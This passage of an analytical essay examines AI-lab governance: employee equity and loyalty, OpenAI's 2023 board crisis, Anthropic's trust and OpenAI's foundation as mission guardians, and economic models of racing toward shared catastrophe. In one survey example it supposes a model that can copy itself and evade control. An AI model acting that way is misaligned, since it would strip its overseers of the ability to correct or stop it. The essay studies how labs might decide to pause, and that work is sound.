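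Since then, rising share prices have made loyalty even harder to interpret. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026. An employee who held $10 million of shares at the start of that period would have had more than $40 million by the end, even allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold to investors. Someone who turned down an extra $20 million from Meta to keep those shares would have come out ahead financially, whether or not they cared about safety.

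Suppose a rival offers a researcher $10 million more than her lab pays her, and she would lose her unvested shares by leaving. If she expects those shares to gain $12 million, we can't infer anything about her motivation from her decision to stay. If she expects a gain of only $4 million, something else about the job must be worth at least $6 million to her. That could be safety, but it could also be her colleagues, the computing power or the chance to work on the best model in the world. Frontier AI is exciting science, and a 2004 study by Scott Stern, cited by Cassar and Meier, found that scientists "pay to be scientists" by accepting lower salaries.

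Amodei seems to share some of this uncertainty. According to Fore, Amodei has reportedly worried that such large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees who are genuinely committed to the mission.

### Who leaves and who stays

Even if every employee cared only about safety, they might not press for a pause. People who think it is wrong to build frontier AI mostly don't join frontier labs, and those who come to think so after joining tend to leave.

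Suppose 100 safety-minded researchers could work at a careful lab. Half think the lab should keep building frontier AI systems, and half think nobody should build them. Forty of the supporters join, along with ten of the opponents, who perhaps hope to change the lab from inside. The original group was evenly split, but 80 percent of the recruits support building. If 5 percent of the supporters and 30 percent of the opponents then leave each year, support reaches 88 percent after two years. Nobody has changed their mind, but a manager who polled the staff might think the critics had been persuaded.

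This differs from the dilution that comes with rapid hiring because the motivated staff remain motivated, but the kind of motivation changes. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organization gets worse, the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, so it loses those who would have complained the loudest.

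Supporters of building might still favor a pause if the evidence got bad enough, but selection can also affect how bad it has to get. Suppose one researcher would stop at a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and another at 30 percent. If both come to believe the chance is 10 percent, the first quits and the second stays. Each time the danger appears to grow, the lab may lose the people who would have argued for a pause at that level.

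Departures from OpenAI fit this pattern fairly well, although the motives were often mixed. OpenAI lost seven senior safety-minded people at once when Anthropic's founders left. They were worried about safety, but some former employees told Nolan that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a role. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. Murati left that September and started Thinking Machines the following year.

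Staff who left OpenAI to start their own labs became its competitors, so people who leave over safety can end up increasing the pressure on everyone to hurry. Leaving also wasn't much of a financial sacrifice for the founders. Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence within months of its launch and about $2 billion into Thinking Machines before it had a product.

A resignation is better evidence of sincerity when the person leaving stands to lose something. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to take the shares after the policy became public, but he had already refused by then.

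Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reports that he was worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating what AI can do. He had been at the company for four months and needed six for his shares to vest, so he left with none (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Several researchers at other labs, particularly Google, had also quit over safety, but after years in the job and presumably with their shares.

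Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which makes it hard to doubt that he meant what he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but that would be a strange motive for a warning about the whole industry. His sincerity doesn't establish that he was right about Anthropic. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was concerned about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

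He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. This is one person's impression after four months, but it supports the view that a safety mission can give a lab's staff reasons to race.

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The two researchers agreed about a serious danger, but Hubinger stayed. This rules out the simplest version of the skeptical view, in which everyone who stays has talked themselves out of worrying. Hubinger may think that he reduces the risk by being there. Shares could also influence such a choice, but we can't tell from his reply whether they did.

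It also shows that Anthropic's staff can criticize the company in public, though doing so doesn't necessarily get it to stop. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, but in November he was still trying to stop Anthropic from outside. On the day of its listing, he joined more than 100 protesters at its San Francisco headquarters who were demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, according to Nolan.

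### The culture inside Anthropic

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Many of its early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. By late 2026 the business was very different, and of the more than 600 open positions that Fore counted, about 120 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering.

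An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had kept to its original aim of building AI around safety and people. According to NPR, Amodei said on the day of the listing that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start.

Five former employees are a small and unrepresentative sample of a company of more than 5,000. Dissatisfied employees are more likely to leave, which makes the remaining staff look united and the former staff look unhappy. Their account is still useful, because current employees have more to lose by criticizing the company and more reason to believe in it.

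Amodei is clearly trying to preserve the culture. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that he spends up to 40 percent of his time on it. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article saying that he leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests."

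Besley and Ghatak's *The Evolution of Motivation* models how newcomers take on their colleagues' values. In the model, a founder who believes in the mission can keep it going until enough of the staff share it for the mission to cover its own costs. Amodei's efforts may serve the same purpose, but they also tie the staff's beliefs to one person's judgment. His workforce would probably be unusually receptive if he decided that the danger was too high, but it might be slow to correct him if he wrongly decided that it was acceptable, as Bénabou's work on groupthink suggests. The near-unanimous staff letter at OpenAI in 2023 shows that a united workforce can be very powerful without necessarily pushing for caution.

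### How to tell conviction from money

Anonymous surveys would be a good start, as long as they asked about specific pauses, because almost everyone at a lab will agree that it should stop if AI becomes too dangerous. A survey could ask whether staff would support a six-month halt if tests found that a model could copy itself and evade control, even if no rival had agreed to stop and the lab's shares would probably fall by 30 percent. Changing one condition at a time would show what their support depends on. If support collapsed only when rivals kept going, staff probably believe the argument for racing, but if it collapsed when the shares fell, money is the likelier explanation.

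An outside organization would have to run the survey, because staff may not trust their employer to keep their answers secret. The survey should also include people who have recently left. Otherwise, when opponents of continuing leave, the higher support among the remaining staff would look like a change of opinion.

Anthropic's listing offers another test of whether owning shares keeps staff quiet. The restrictions on selling most of the staff's shares will presumably end on dates unrelated to how dangerous the latest model is. If shares have been keeping people quiet, resignations and internal objections should rise once staff can sell. Some people will leave because they are rich, so the reasons they give and where they go next matter too. A researcher who retires is weaker evidence than one who moves to a lower-paid job in AI safety. If hardly anyone objects even after selling, that would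 be evidence that staff sincerely support what the lab is doing, though selection could still explain why they do.

Comparing the pay of safety and product staff could also help, but salaries alone would be misleading. Suppose a safety researcher earns $2 million a year and could earn $3 million elsewhere, while a product engineer earns $1.5 million and could earn $1.6 million. The safety researcher is better paid but gives up ten times as much to stay. A lab would therefore need to record the outside offers its staff turn down, including the expected value of any shares. Even then, the $1 million the researcher gives up would measure how much she values her current work, and she might no longer be willing to give it up if a pause took that work away.

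## Who decides when to stop, and whether they can be trusted to

Employees can press for a pause, but someone with authority has to order one. That person usually knows more about the danger than the investors, employees and members of the public affected by the decision.

### A decision that outsiders can't check

*Profit with purpose?* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017) models a manager who chooses between a commercial action and a social one. Everyone can see which she picks, but only she knows whether the social benefit was worth the lost profit this time. A manager who doesn't care about the benefit can always choose the commercial action and claim that circumstances called for it. Ghatak points out that a devoted manager can always choose the social action and make the same excuse.

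Suppose that continuing earns an AI lab 10. Pausing earns it only 4, but adds a social gain of 9 if the danger is real and 3 if it isn't, since even a needless pause gives safety research time to catch up. (These numbers are illustrative, and so are the results that follow from them.)

| Profit plus social gain | Danger is real | No danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 10 | 10 |
| Pause | 13 | 7 |

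If the chance of real danger is 20 percent, a lab that always continues produces 10 on average, and one that always pauses produces 8.2. A manager who pauses only when the danger is real produces 10.6, so her judgment adds 0.6 over the better fixed rule. If the chance were 50 percent, both fixed rules would produce 10 and perfect judgment would produce 11.5, a gain of 1.5.

Whether she uses her judgment well depends on what she gains. Let *s* be the share of the profit that she keeps and *w* the weight she puts on the social gain. A pause costs her 6*s*. If the danger is real, she pauses when 9*w* is more than 6*s*, which means that *w*/*s* is above 2/3. If there is no danger, she still pauses when 3*w* is more than 6*s*, which means that *w*/*s* is above 2. She makes the right decision in both cases only if

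2/3 < *w*/*s* < 2.

Below that range she never pauses, and above it she always does.

More equity lowers the ratio. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), or roughly 1.4 percent of the company. A founder with this stake who values a dollar of benefit to the public as much as one cent of her own has a ratio of about 0.7, so she decides correctly, but only just. With twice as many shares, she would have a ratio of about 0.35 and would never pause. If she gave away 80 percent of her shares, as the founders have pledged to do, and didn't care what happened to the money afterward, her ratio would be about 3.5 and she would pause every time.

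The upper limit exists only because a needless pause does some good in this example. If it did none, even a very devoted manager would have no reason to order one, and if it handed the lead to a careless rival, it would do harm. The lower limit depends on how bad the danger is. If pausing in the face of real danger were worth 900 instead of 9, a manager would pause at any ratio above 1/150. So the model gives little reason to worry about a manager who knows that a catastrophe is coming, and more reason to worry about one who has to decide whether a moderate danger justifies the lost sales.

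Besley and Ghatak's solution is to choose managers whose own motives put them in the right range, so that the company can keep a flexible mission. That is hard when nobody can measure *w*, and a manager who starts in the right range may leave it as she collects shares. Another solution is to give someone else a say. Ghatak mentions a 2010 proposal by Katz and Page for companies to appoint "mission-sympathetic parties" to balance profit and purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a strong version of this, called a mission guardian. A mission guardian is a person or body that investors didn't choose and that can override them for the sake of the mission.

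### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Their statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft reportedly learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

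Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. It also reportedly asked Dario Amodei to lead a merged OpenAI and Anthropic, but he declined. Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at the company.

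On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanding that they all resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, the signatories wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They also claimed that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the staff at 770 people, and nearly all of them signed. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

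Many of the people who signed also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares now had reason to fear that they would soon be worth nothing.

Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the board gave way on Tuesday night, four days after dismissing Altman. He returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat, alongside two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The share sale later went ahead, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

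People still disagree about how far the dispute concerned safety. A law firm's review for the new board found a breakdown in trust and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to Gioino, former directors also testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. The crisis shows that directors with an undisputed legal right to make a decision could fail to make it last. It doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to pause something, because this board wasn't trying to.

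Money explains part of this, because staff with large shareholdings had a lot to lose. The directors' silence probably contributed too. They asked 770 people to accept a drastic decision without showing them the reasons, which is the problem in Besley and Ghatak's model, and most of the staff liked Altman and knew him better than they knew the board. A board that ordered a pause could at least publish the test results that had alarmed it. Some employees would find them convincing, although their shares would still lose value.

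Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Employees could leave together and keep doing similar work, since Microsoft already had a license to much of OpenAI's technology. Otherwise, each would have had to find a new job separately, and the team would have broken up. The board controlled the company but couldn't prevent its researchers from re-forming it elsewhere.

### Whether guardians can do too much

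Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, giving in because they need investors' money, the founder, and staff who hold shares. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that this may happen but think guardians may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss guardians for bad decisions. Nor can anyone reward them for good ones, because there is no measure of benefit to humanity on which to base a bonus. They may therefore harm both investors and their own mission.

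In one example, OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors, and the result was the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried told Gioino that the directors thought Altman couldn't be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, and he is still there, while the directors who cared about safety and leading safety-minded researchers have left.

The other example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to give the brand its own board, with independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, but the independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's "social mission." For about 20 years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

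In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the brand would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022, before the license expired, Unilever gave the Israeli company a permanent right to sell the ice cream, so the directors' attempt to end the sales had the opposite effect. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company in 2025.

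The damage to Unilever is harder to measure than this account suggests. Gioino reports that its shares fell 8 percent in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of at least $20 billion. But in that first week Unilever also warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margin. In January 2022, at the end of the six months, investors reacted badly to its failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. The boycott may well have cost Unilever more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, but it can't account for the whole $20 billion. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers, which the paper discloses.

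Besley and Ghatak's model gives some support to the idea that guardians can pause too often. A guardian who keeps none of the profit has an *s* of zero, so if she cares about the social gain at all, she will pause every time unless she treats investors' losses as a real cost even though she doesn't bear them. A guardian who valued a dollar of gain equally no matter who received it would have a ratio of 1 and make the right decision in both cases. So besides being disinterested, guardians have to care about what a pause would cost other people.

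There is very little evidence from real companies. Fried and Reiter know of only three firms whose guardians could override investors for a mission that conflicted sharply with profit, and only two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, fully protected the guardians from dismissal. Both arrangements broke down, Ben & Jerry's after 21 years and OpenAI's more than four years after it began taking investors' money. That is two breakdowns in about 26 years, or one every 13 years. With so few cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one breakdown every four years to about one a century, and this assumes that an ice cream brand and an AI lab face the same risk.

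The choice of companies also affects the result. Fried and Reiter leave out the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which have investors but are controlled by charitable owners, because those owners' missions fit well with making money. Leaving them out is reasonable, since a pause would set the mission against profit. But a count of public breakdowns misses whatever the guardians achieved quietly. If Ben & Jerry's directors persuaded Unilever to drop a dozen bad ideas between 2000 and 2021, few people outside the two companies would know.

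I would also question whether "too much" is the right description.

 

The guardians lost in both cases. Ben & Jerry's directors couldn't stop Unilever from selling the license rights, and OpenAI's directors couldn't keep their staff. Both groups had less power in practice than their formal authority suggested, and both took a drastic step when a smaller one might have succeeded. OpenAI's whole workforce probably wouldn't have threatened to leave over a delay to a single product.

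Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose fully protected guardians again. The evidence so far supports them. According to Gioino, neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted guardians when they left OpenAI to start their own labs. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two labs will do little good if other labs take up whatever the guardians turn down.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

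Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. By law, shareholders normally choose a public benefit corporation's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would affect people far beyond Anthropic. It therefore created a special class of stock for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The stock let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

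Since the listing in November 2026, the board has had seven seats. Ortutay describes how the company fills them:

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
| --- | --- |
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the vote |
| One | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

Ortutay expects the founders to control the nominating committee, so the seventh director would need the approval of both the founders and the trust. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, counts this seat as the trust's, which gives the trust four of the seven seats. The trust does elect this director, but it can't fill the seat with someone the committee rejects.

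The founders' 50.1 percent comes from a single jointly owned share. It pays them nothing, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the group, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust should therefore become more powerful as the founders leave.

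Suppose the trust's three directors want to pause and the founders don't. They need the seventh director's vote. If each of the three would back a pause on the available evidence with a probability of 80 percent, but the compromise candidate would do so with a probability of only 40 percent, the chance of getting all four votes is about 20 percent. If the trust could choose the seventh director freely and found another 80 percent supporter, the chance would be about 41 percent. (Real directors talk to each other, so their votes wouldn't be independent in this way.)

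The trustees can't order a pause themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it would have to do so through its directors. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with those directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority. The model could be on sale before the trustees finished that process.

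The trust hasn't always used its power to appoint directors. One of the four board seats it fills fell vacant in May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned, and was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. If the trustees had expected a fight over safety, they would presumably have hurried to fill the seat. They may also have seen no fight coming and wanted to choose carefully.

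Defenders can fairly reply that a guardian can have influence without winning votes. Managers who know that the trust elects most of the board may drop a risky plan before anyone objects. The charter, as loops describes it, also requires Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to respond. And a board that ordered a pause would have enough money to wait. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, which is less than a third of its cash.

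### Who can get rid of the trust

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic may have avoided a crisis like OpenAI's because its investors can dismiss its guardians. When they wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust's control without the trustees' consent. They call this a kill switch, and Anthropic calls it a failsafe. Fried told Gioino that it makes the arrangement workable, because guardians who know investors can remove them will back off before they go too far. The same fear could also make them back off from a justified pause.

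The full terms on which shareholders could override the trust weren't public. In a post, loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the preliminary prospectus as allowing the founders to do so if employees join them. Employees other than the founders now get a special class of stock that, according to Anthropic, votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described these planned votes as tie-breakers. Public shareholders have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, by Zinner's account, but their shares carry no general vote. If ending the trust takes a large majority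 of the general vote, outside investors can't do it without the founders.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees have less to fear from Wall Street than Fried and Reiter suggested, and more to fear from inside the company. Trustees who backed a pause against the founders' wishes would need to keep the support of employees, who hold a great deal of stock. Employees who objected, as OpenAI's staff did by letter in 2023, would in effect be able to do so through a formal vote.

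A pause would be much safer if the founders wanted it. Together, the founders and the trust elect every director, so if they agreed, public shareholders could do little except sell. Anthropic's structure therefore protects a cautious founder from investors much better than it protects the public from an incautious founder. Investors don't seem to mind founder control in general. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. But those companies were mostly protecting their founders' plans for growth rather than a right to stop growing.

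### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

The OpenAI Foundation appears to have stronger formal powers, even after the October 2025 restructuring. It chooses every director, and its Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can require extra safety measures or halt a release.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors it chooses | Three alone, and one with consent | All |
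| Financial stake | None | About 26 percent of the company |
| Who picks its members | Existing trustees | Existing Foundation directors |
| Direct power to halt a release | No | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Who can check it | Apparently the founders and employees together | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

Who the directors are matters more than the table suggests. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, which makes another attempt to dismiss him unlikely. This suggests the Foundation will probably do too little for now. But Fried also thinks the restructuring constrains the directors no more than the old rules did in 2023, and that their successors could be as disruptive as the directors at Ben & Jerry's. Arrangements like this have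 to work for decades, and nobody knows who the later directors will be.

Defenders of the Foundation can point to the attorneys general, who have no stake in OpenAI's share price and required its directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. In Besley and Ghatak's model, that rule sets *s* to zero and would produce a pause every time, but OpenAI doesn't always pause. Its directors may believe that releasing models serves the mission, or the rule may have little effect on how they think. Anthropic, by contrast, asks its trustees to weigh stockholders' interests alongside the public's.

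The attorneys general could also relax the rules. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, the company might well ask them to change the agreement. He also thinks it unimportant that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the Foundation still has its veto. That seems right if the Foundation is willing to use it.

### What the guardians can find out

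In Besley and Ghatak's model, the manager knows whether the danger is real. Guardians usually don't, so they depend on what managers tell them or on tests that may be wrong.

Suppose a board relies on a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance of real danger, 100 decisions would bring 16 true alarms and 16 false ones. In the earlier example, a pause gains 3 when the danger is real and loses 3 when it isn't, so a board that paused at every alarm would do no better than one that never paused. A test that was right 90 percent of the time would provide half the benefit of perfect judgment.

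If the social gain from pausing in the face of real danger were 90 instead of 9, the board should pause even when the 80 percent test detected no danger, because about 6 percent of its all-clears would be wrong. Guardians therefore need to know how reliable the tests are as well as their results, and that takes technical knowledge.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. At the end of October 2026 its four members were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions on incomplete data, but none of the four built a career on testing AI systems, so they would need help to challenge the company's researchers. The evaluators Anthropic has agreed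 to admit could provide that help if they report to the trustees as well as to management.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people inside Silicon Valley are so sure they are helping humanity that they may not ask the right questions. Her concern is a reason to appoint trustees from outside the industry, even if they have less expertise. A board could include both insiders and outsiders, though with five trustees it could have only a few of each.

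Outsiders can better judge the people who guard a lab's mission if they can see what those people do. Gadinis expects a public listing of Anthropic to help, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to earn their trust by answering. Sharma wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release remains in force after a lab misses a revenue target. So far, outsiders have little evidence. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he couldn't say whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee could publish each year how many releases it had reviewed and how many it had delayed without revealing trade secrets.

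## Whether rivals fill the gap when a careful lab stops

A board that can stop a launch still has to predict how other labs will respond, because their response heavily affects whether the launch would raise or lower overall risk. Economists have studied this mostly with models, with conflicting results.

### Why competition may not corrupt an ordinary firm

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, argue that competition doesn't necessarily make firms behave worse, even when customers prefer the harmful product. Many people conclude that it does, since companies often excuse the harm they do by saying a rival would do it anyway.

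In their model, each firm sets a price and chooses how carefully to behave. Its owner cares about profit and about harm to others. Suppose an AI company can train its chatbot to refuse more dangerous requests. This costs $2 per subscription, and customers find the refusals annoying, so they would pay $1 less. The owner would give up $4 to prevent the harm that one careless subscription does. She adds the refusals and cuts her price by $1 to keep her customers. That costs her $3 of profit per subscription, which is less than the $4 the improvement is worth to her. (The numbers are illustrative.)

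Her choice is the same whether she has one rival or fifty. More competition makes customers quicker to leave a firm that offers them a worse deal, so being careful costs it more sales. But competition also lowers the profit on each sale, so losing one matters less. Dewatripont and Tirole show that the two effects cancel exactly. The owner adds care until

*α* × *W*′ = *c*′ + *φ*′,

where *W*′ is the harm that a little more care prevents per unit sold, *α* is the weight she puts on that harm, *c*′ is the cost of the extra care per unit, and *φ*′ is how much less customers will pay. She chooses the same level of care whether she counts only the harm from her own sales or also thinks about what her customers would otherwise buy from a rival. Believing in replacement logic therefore doesn't make her any less careful.

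The result depends on the seller being free to change her price. If a regulator fixes the price, she can attract these customers only by cutting corners, and more competition does make firms behave worse.

Competition can also leave an owner with too little profit to cover her precautions. If it reduces the profit on a careless subscription from $5 to $2, the careful version loses $1 on every sale, and she has to drop some precautions or close. Dewatripont and Tirole find that very ethical firms and nonprofits copy less ethical rivals when competition is intense. A saintly owner with no budget limit, however, would even sell at a loss to win customers from a careless rival. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest protecting very ethical organizations from intense competition with for-profit firms rather than weakening competition law for everyone.

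A safety-minded lab could easily be one of these exceptions. Anthropic has enough cash to accept lower profits for a while, but a smaller lab that needs this year's sales to buy next year's chips does not.

### When customers can't tell who is careful

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that customers can usually see how each firm behaves. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) instead assume that customers know only how careful the industry is on average, so one firm's good conduct improves the reputation of all its competitors.

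Suppose customers would pay $3 more for a careful product that costs $2 more to make. If they can see how each firm behaves, even an owner who cares only about profit will be careful. If they can see only the average of three firms, one firm's care raises the price it can charge by just $1, which doesn't cover the extra $2, so that owner won't be careful. With ten firms, the price rises by only 30 cents. In the equation above, *φ*′ becomes *φ*′/*n*, where *n* is the number of firms.

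The effect reverses if customers dislike care, because a careful firm then shares the penalty with its rivals. The owner's conscience, *α*, has the same effect however many firms there are. Baland and Ferroni's objection therefore matters more for a lab that hopes customers will reward safety than for one whose founders would pay for it themselves.

Even without this objection, the original result fits frontier AI poorly. It assumes that harm and the cost of care both grow in proportion to sales. But a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe whether it had a thousand users or a billion. Safety research also costs about the same for a small lab as for a large one, so dividing the market among more labs raises the cost of that research per customer.

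The biggest difference from the ordinary market is that competition doesn't shrink the prize. It may reduce the profit on a chatbot subscription, but not the advantage of building the most powerful AI first. A lab also can't make up for coming second by cutting its prices. Competition still makes being careful a greater disadvantage, but the prize no longer shrinks to cancel this out.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that fierce competition should push AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of ordinary accident, since that work is hard to separate from making a better product. But it also argues that they neglect research on catastrophic risks, and it cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

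### Racing toward a disaster that everyone shares

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of even a huge disaster won't stop labs from racing if everyone would suffer it equally.

Suppose either of two labs can launch a very powerful AI. A launch costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of working, in which case the lab that launched gets a prize of 20 and its rival gets nothing. If the launch fails, each lab loses 100. The lab that launches can expect 16 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of disaster and 10 for the launch, or −14 overall. If it lets its rival launch instead, it still bears the risk and can expect −20. So it launches, although both labs would be better off if neither did.

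If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the payoff is −194 for launching and −200 for not launching. Launching is still better by 6, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same whether or not the lab launches.

A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to launch. If the rival's system had only a 70 percent chance of working, the lab would expect to lose 30 by letting the rival launch first, so it would launch for any prize, however small. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium." It grows with the size of the disaster, so the lab that takes the danger most seriously is also the most eager to launch, in line with the case for racing.

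Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that if the lab holds back, the rival launches when the lab would have. But in the model, more research time also makes a launch safer. If holding back delayed the rival's launch until its system had a 90 percent chance of working, the lab's expected payoff would be −10, compared with −14 from launching. Even a fairly short delay could therefore reverse the result.

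Other models find that restraint can last. Tan describes one from the research organization RAND in which two players decide whether to race before the race begins. Both can hold back if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of being first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the earlier model in which a leader sometimes pauses to let safety research catch up, the players do not race forever if the risk is high enough. When waiting can reduce the danger, its size again affects whether they race.

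Sharing the prize would also help in Tan's model. With the original numbers, a rule that gave the loser 40 percent would stop the labs from launching until the prize was large enough to justify the danger to both. But such a rule would have to bind both labs before either knew who would win.

### What happens with more labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models races with different numbers of firms. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed and the AI that wins is more dangerous.

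Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving powerful AI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Below that same level, giving each firm more resources makes the winning AI safer because some of the extra money can go into safety, but above it, more resources make the winning AI more dangerous.

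These results suggest that a lab leaving the race may help, even if its chips go to the remaining labs. But the results concern the number of labs. If the lab that leaves would have built a much safer system than the others, the harm from losing it could outweigh the benefit of fewer competitors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of one lab slowing down. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits.

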